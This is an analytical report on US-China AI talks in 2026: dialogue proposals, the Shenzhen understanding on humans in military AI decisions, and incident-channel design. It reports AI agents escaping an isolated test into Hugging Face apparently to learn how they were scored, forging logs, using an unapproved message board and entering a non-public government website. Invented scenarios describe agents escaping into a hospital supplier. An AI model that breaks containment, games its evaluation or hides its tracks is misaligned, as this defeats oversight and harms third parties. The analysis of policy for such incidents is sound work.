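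Americans began debating the purpose of the dialogue before the governments had settled on its form. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to compare their methods without negotiating, an approach they call "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

Triolo would go further, and thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biological threats, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants limits on both countries' AI, but only modest ones for the United States.

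The table applies the three proposals to a hypothetical case in which a Chinese company is about to release a downloadable model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does.

| Proposal | Before the release | If criminals then use the model against an American bank |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of technical practice | The company can use tests that specialists from both countries have discussed; China alone decides whether to allow the release | The specialists compare notes on what the tests missed |
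| Crisis mechanism with red lines | Both governments have said in advance what they will not tolerate | Officials use an agreed procedure to establish who was behind the attack |
| Mutual constraints | China has promised to hold back or limit models this capable | Washington can say that China broke its promise |

Exchanging practices would prevent harm in this case only if the tests were good and China acted on the results. Expecting both may be optimistic, though Chinese banks would be at risk too. Such an exchange is also the easiest of the three to begin. Singer suggests comparing how each country organises red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. He would withhold specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that draw sensitive data out of models, because a detailed test for a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions.

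American secrecy limits such an exchange too. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The agencies test mainly for hacking ability. Both the test and the score that triggers a review are classified, so American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts little about the testing.

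Red lines would be harder to agree on than a crisis mechanism. Both countries' intelligence services break into foreign computers, so neither country is likely to sign a definition of AI-enabled hacking that covers its own operations. Both could still benefit from a way to ask each other what happened after an incident. Scholars at Fudan University point out that AI makes it harder for a government to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. In the imagined case, criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it in an attack, and the United States might suspect the Chinese state.

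Binding limits looked least likely. The American president had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" at the summit, and China was dismissing proposals to slow down as fear-mongering, so McGuire's plan had no obvious supporter in either government. Its uneven terms also conflict with China's demand that any limits apply equally.

The governments' September agreement falls between the first two proposals. MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested in July that the two sides might promise to contact each other outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happened, and the agreement's incident channel is close to that. They had thought Triolo's mechanism too ambitious for the next phase, and the agreement does not include his red lines.

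### How Chinese commentators saw the talks

The Fudan scholars want talks between the two governments to address crises, miscalculation, misuse and the risks of military AI, and multilateral bodies to handle wider rules. This is closer to Triolo's plan than to a purely technical exchange, and it would bring back military AI, which the September texts left out. The scholars report that American strategists see a communication mechanism for military AI as limited but feasible. They also cite a Brookings analysis that recommends channels for the two countries to notify each other of incidents and sort risks into categories.

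They wrote that American hawks believe China joins AI talks to buy time while it catches up, and so want maximum pressure alongside any dialogue. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump wanted the talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both theories assume that the other country sought talks out of weakness, but both countries would have reason to keep a hacking tool from criminals even if neither theory were true.

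The scholars cite a measure from Stanford University and the website Chatbot Arena on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Two months later, Bessent said China was "substantially behind". The scholars and Bessent were comparing different abilities. Chatbot Arena users choose which of two answers they prefer, and a model can write answers that people like without being able to find an unknown flaw in an operating system. Chatbot Arena therefore does not measure the lead that mattered most for the talks, which Mythos had revealed in April.

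### Doubts about staff and authority

Even a modest exchange needs people who understand AI models and can make commitments for their governments. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who understand the models are usually not the ones who can make those commitments.

The best American testers of frontier models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI relies on companies to submit their models voluntarily and cannot block a release. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for now. The National Security Agency has more power, but sending an intelligence agency to a first meeting with China would be provocative. Bessent has the president's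 confidence, but his staff is small and his department has never had much to do with AI.

China has a similar problem. Its counterpart to CAISI is a network of universities and laboratories that does no testing itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the agencies that regulate or fund AI. He Lifeng has the rank but is mainly responsible for finance and trade.

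Asia Society concludes that support from the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments build institutions that combine expertise with authority. It expects this to take at least a year or two. The argument is persuasive for any plan to compare tests or define dangerous abilities, but weaker for a simple warning, which needs only an official authorised to pass it on and another who will believe it.

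It also suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, because neither government wants that knowledge to spread and the US Energy Department's laboratories have tested models for nuclear risks since 2024. Hacking is a more delicate subject, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure. But Mythos had made hacking the more urgent subject, and trade officials were in charge as the two governments approached their November meeting.

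## October to December 2026, the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the new dialogue's aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His agenda had grown since May, when he talked mainly about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. China had not publicly adopted it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that Beijing's summary mentions only an exchange on risks and benefits.

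### What the two governments reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

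VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. The presidents did issue a joint statement with Vladimir Putin the same day, which covered reducing nuclear risks, among other subjects, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

China's account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had said much the same at the White House in September. His words could apply equally to weapons or to a laboratory model that escapes its developers. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. These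 Chinese accounts neither confirm nor contradict Bessent's.

Trump gave yet another description of the result. On 20 November he told reporters that AI "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether he meant the military understanding. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, and at the APEC summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Opposing rules from international bodies is consistent with accepting a deal between two presidents, but he also told the reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times.

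Bessent's report is probably broadly right, because he was at the meeting and the principle commits neither country to much. But he was listing the achievements of a trip that had produced few others, and a Treasury secretary on live television is unlikely to have chosen military terms carefully.

### Broader than Lima, with less behind it

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional war, including the drones and missiles that both sides are preparing for the Taiwan Strait. An AI error seems much more likely there than in a nuclear launch.

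The Shenzhen understanding is less well documented than the Lima statement, however. In Lima, both governments published the same eleven words about human control, so anyone can cite China's own text against it. The only source to cite for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's interview, so if an American complained that a Chinese weapon broke it, China could deny ever having said what Bessent described.

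Bessent's standard is also lower than the one set in Lima, where the presidents asked for human "control" over a decision. He said only that humans should be "involved", which would cover an analyst who helps draw up a target list or a technician who switches the system on. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major actions, which would have been unnecessary if he had meant that a person must take every decision.

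"Major" is just as hard to define. A military could measure an action by the size of the force, the number of people likely to die, or the political consequences. If a single patrol drone sank a coast guard cutter, the action would be small by the first two measures but might start a war.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Congress could define those decisions for American forces. The Epoch Times reported that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June on human responsibility for military AI. Neither has passed, and they would not bind China.

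### A swarm, a missile defence and a cyberattack

Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Three hypothetical cases show how much depends on the answer.

Suppose a commander releases 200 drones over a stretch of sea with orders to attack any enemy warship they find. This is clearly a major operation launched by a person, but the drones then choose their own targets, which makes them autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. If they find ships over ten minutes, a new target appears every three seconds on average. One officer could press a button that often but could not check the pictures. Approving each attack properly would take dozens of operators, as well as radio links that survive jamming.

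A warship's crew can set its missile defence to fire automatically. The ship's radar might first detect a missile flying just above the waves when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. The crew can watch and perhaps stop a mistaken shot, but it can't decide on every shot against several missiles at once. Read literally, "any military decisions" includes these shots. No navy would give up such a defence, so either the presidents did not mean every decision or switching the system on counts as involvement. If it does, the commander who released the drone swarm can also claim to have been involved.

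In the last case, an officer tells a group of AI agents to disable the computers that run an enemy's military port. The agents look for weaknesses and choose their own routes, in thousands of small steps. One route runs through a software supplier that also serves hospitals, and the agents shut down the hospitals too. The officer started the operation but never decided to attack a hospital. Nobody could have known beforehand whether the operation was major, because its size depended on what the agents did. If an intelligence agency had run it, the government could also argue that it was not a military action.

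| Case | If a person only has to start the operation | If a person has to approve each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Allowed | Allowed only with many operators and working radio links |
| Automatic missile defence | Allowed | Impossible in a large attack |
| Cyberattack by AI agents | Allowed | Unclear, since no one has defined which steps count as attacks |

The understanding forbids almost nothing either country is known to plan under the looser reading, but forbids things both already do under the stricter one. A usable rule would have to treat the cases separately. It might exempt defence against incoming missiles, limit swarms to an area and time the commander has checked, and require agents to stop and ask before entering a network outside their orders. The Pentagon's directive already contains versions of the first two provisions for American weapons. The requirement for agents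 would be new, and probably the hardest for the other side to check.

Trump and Xi met seven weeks after the Pentagon announced its Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing Bessent said would require a change to it.

### What an incident channel would need

In his November speech, Bessent said each government would use the incident channel to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes reported that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify as serious or what should happen after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

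The threshold for reporting an incident matters most. If the governments report only incidents that have killed people or caused great damage, the warning will come too late to prevent anything. But officials will miss the useful reports if the governments report every unexpected model behavior. Suppose American laboratories record 1,000 such events a year and five of them could affect China. A duty officer in Beijing who received all 1,000 would find 995 irrelevant and soon stop reading closely.

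The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty depended on the risk, so it applied even before any damage occurred. An equivalent for AI might cover any system that acts outside its orders and either reaches computers in the other country or behaves in a way the other government could take for an attack.

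Someone also has to be on duty to send and receive warnings. In the United States a company will usually know first, so the channel needs a rule for how quickly the company must tell the government. The Treasury leads the dialogue but has no obvious reason to keep an AI specialist on duty overnight. The State Department already runs a 24-hour centre set up to exchange arms-control notifications with Moscow. China would need an office that keeps similar hours and is allowed to act on a message before the leadership has discussed it.

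The timetable below follows an invented case in which an American company's AI agents escape a test and enter the network of a Chinese hospital supplier. The times are illustrative.

| After the company notices | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company starts shutting the agents down and calls the duty officer in Washington |
| 3 hours | Washington tells Beijing which network is affected, that no official ordered the intrusion, and when the traffic should stop |
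| 4 hours | Beijing confirms receipt and alerts the supplier |
| 1 day | Washington sends technical traces that help the supplier find anything the agents left behind |
| 30 days | Washington explains the cause and what the company has changed |

The first message has to go out before anyone knows the cause. It also has to be believable, since a government behind a deliberate attack would call it an accident too. Predicting when the traffic will stop helps a little. If it stops on time, Beijing learns that the sender can control the agents, but not that the intrusion was unintended. Offering logs would help more, but they might reveal an unrepaired flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even these.

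### Earlier hotlines and unanswered calls

The two countries already have emergency telephone lines, and problems with them have rarely been technical. They agreed on a link between their presidents in the late 1990s, and their defence ministries opened another in 2008.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, but President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent roughly twelve hours trying to get Chinese officials to call back. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief Asia adviser, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. China cut several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese army declined the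 US defence secretary's call about the balloon, and China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Some calls have gone through, including those in October 2020 and January 2021 in which General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. Both took place before any incident had occurred. In most of the failed cases, the Chinese side was angry about something the Americans had just done, and officials probably did not want to speak before the leadership had decided on its position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because they could count on using it to resolve a crisis.

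An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by carrying written messages. A duty officer can receive a warning and pass it to a hospital even if no one in Beijing has agreed to talk. The governments could also promise to keep the channel open when they suspend other contacts. They could practise using it, too, as operators of the line between Washington and Moscow did by testing it every hour during the Cold War. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two countries to make a habit of talking before they need to.

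### Would Washington have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, two months before the presidents agreed on the channel. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated. They seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored. In August, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

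Even if the channel had existed by then, Washington would not have had to report the break-in, because the two governments' September texts do not require either side to use the channel. Bessent's description comes closer to requiring a report, since this was a serious incident involving an American model. But Washington could still argue that an attack by a private company's agents on another American company does not concern China.

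The answer under a more precise rule would depend on the trigger:

- If the test is loss of control, Washington should have reported it as soon as it learned that the agents had left their test environment.
- If the test is harm to the other country, the case is less clear. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so Beijing would have had a strong claim to a warning if the agents could have altered those files.
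- If the test is the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, the danger ran mostly the other way. Because the agents had forged logs, American investigators who did not yet know about OpenAI's test might have suspected a foreign state, perhaps China.

That last possibility suggests the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Washington could have asked Beijing whether it knew anything about the attack. A denial would have proved little, but asking would at least have delayed any retaliation.

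A reasonable deadline for a short notice would have been one day after the government learned that the agents had entered another company's network. Waiting for METR to explain why the agents had done this would have delayed the notice until August. The US government might also have learned of the incident late. California's law on frontier models, in force since January, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow for this purpose, and it is debatable whether the law's definition covers a case like this.

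Washington would have had reasons to stay quiet, because a report would have revealed to a rival that a leading American laboratory had lost control of hundreds of agents, and perhaps how good they were at hacking. According to The Epoch Times, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. The Hugging Face attack came from American models, so a Chinese official who heard him might wonder how frank American warnings would be.

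Another OpenAI incident would have been easier to classify. EconoTimes reported that in June one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to China's health ministry, the incident would have met all three tests for a warning, since Beijing could easily have taken the intrusion for espionage.

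### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries. The rule dealt with a way around the existing export controls. These banned shipping the chips to China, but a company in Shanghai could still train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips rented in a Southeast Asian data centre. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story, renting chips abroad had given Chinese companies computing power that they could not buy directly.

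Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been few orders for it.

Even before the rule came out, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent restrictions when He Lifeng spoke to Bessent by video on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention the AI dialogue, although the two men had led it in September. After the rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story, also reported that Bessent's department had helped draft the latest curbs, which were China's main grievance about AI.

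China's most obvious economic weapon was its suspended 2024 ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. On 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and on 30 November it warned American companies that doing business in China was becoming riskier. Beijing called the warning a smear, and its Commerce Ministry said the rule on overseas computing was an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, HK01 (2026) reported.

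### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 17 November the two governments had not announced a date for the exchange they had promised in September. A few days later Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that they had settled on the 27th and were preparing the meeting through their trade negotiators. The newspaper did not report whether He and Bessent would lead it again.

By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that the meeting had taken place or been postponed. November 27 was an awkward date for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving, and it came two days after the tariff announcement. A quiet meeting is possible, but a delay is somewhat more likely, because in September Bessent talked about the AI discussions the same evening and China's Commerce Ministry confirmed them within four days, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue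 on AI* (2026) reported. United Daily News had described the September promise as a meeting in the fourth quarter, but neither government's text allows until the end of December.

The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might count as an exchange of views, and either government could cite it to claim that the promise had been kept, but neither had done so publicly. Five days after the summit, Caixin (2026), a Chinese business magazine, still described the next dialogue as due in November.

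Military contacts were more regular. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and that naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Its account of these meetings does not mention AI. The Korea Times reported that the memorandum on preventing accidents that China had announced in September was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

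Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). They are expected to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for Miami, a new date for the dialogue or an opening date for the incident channel.
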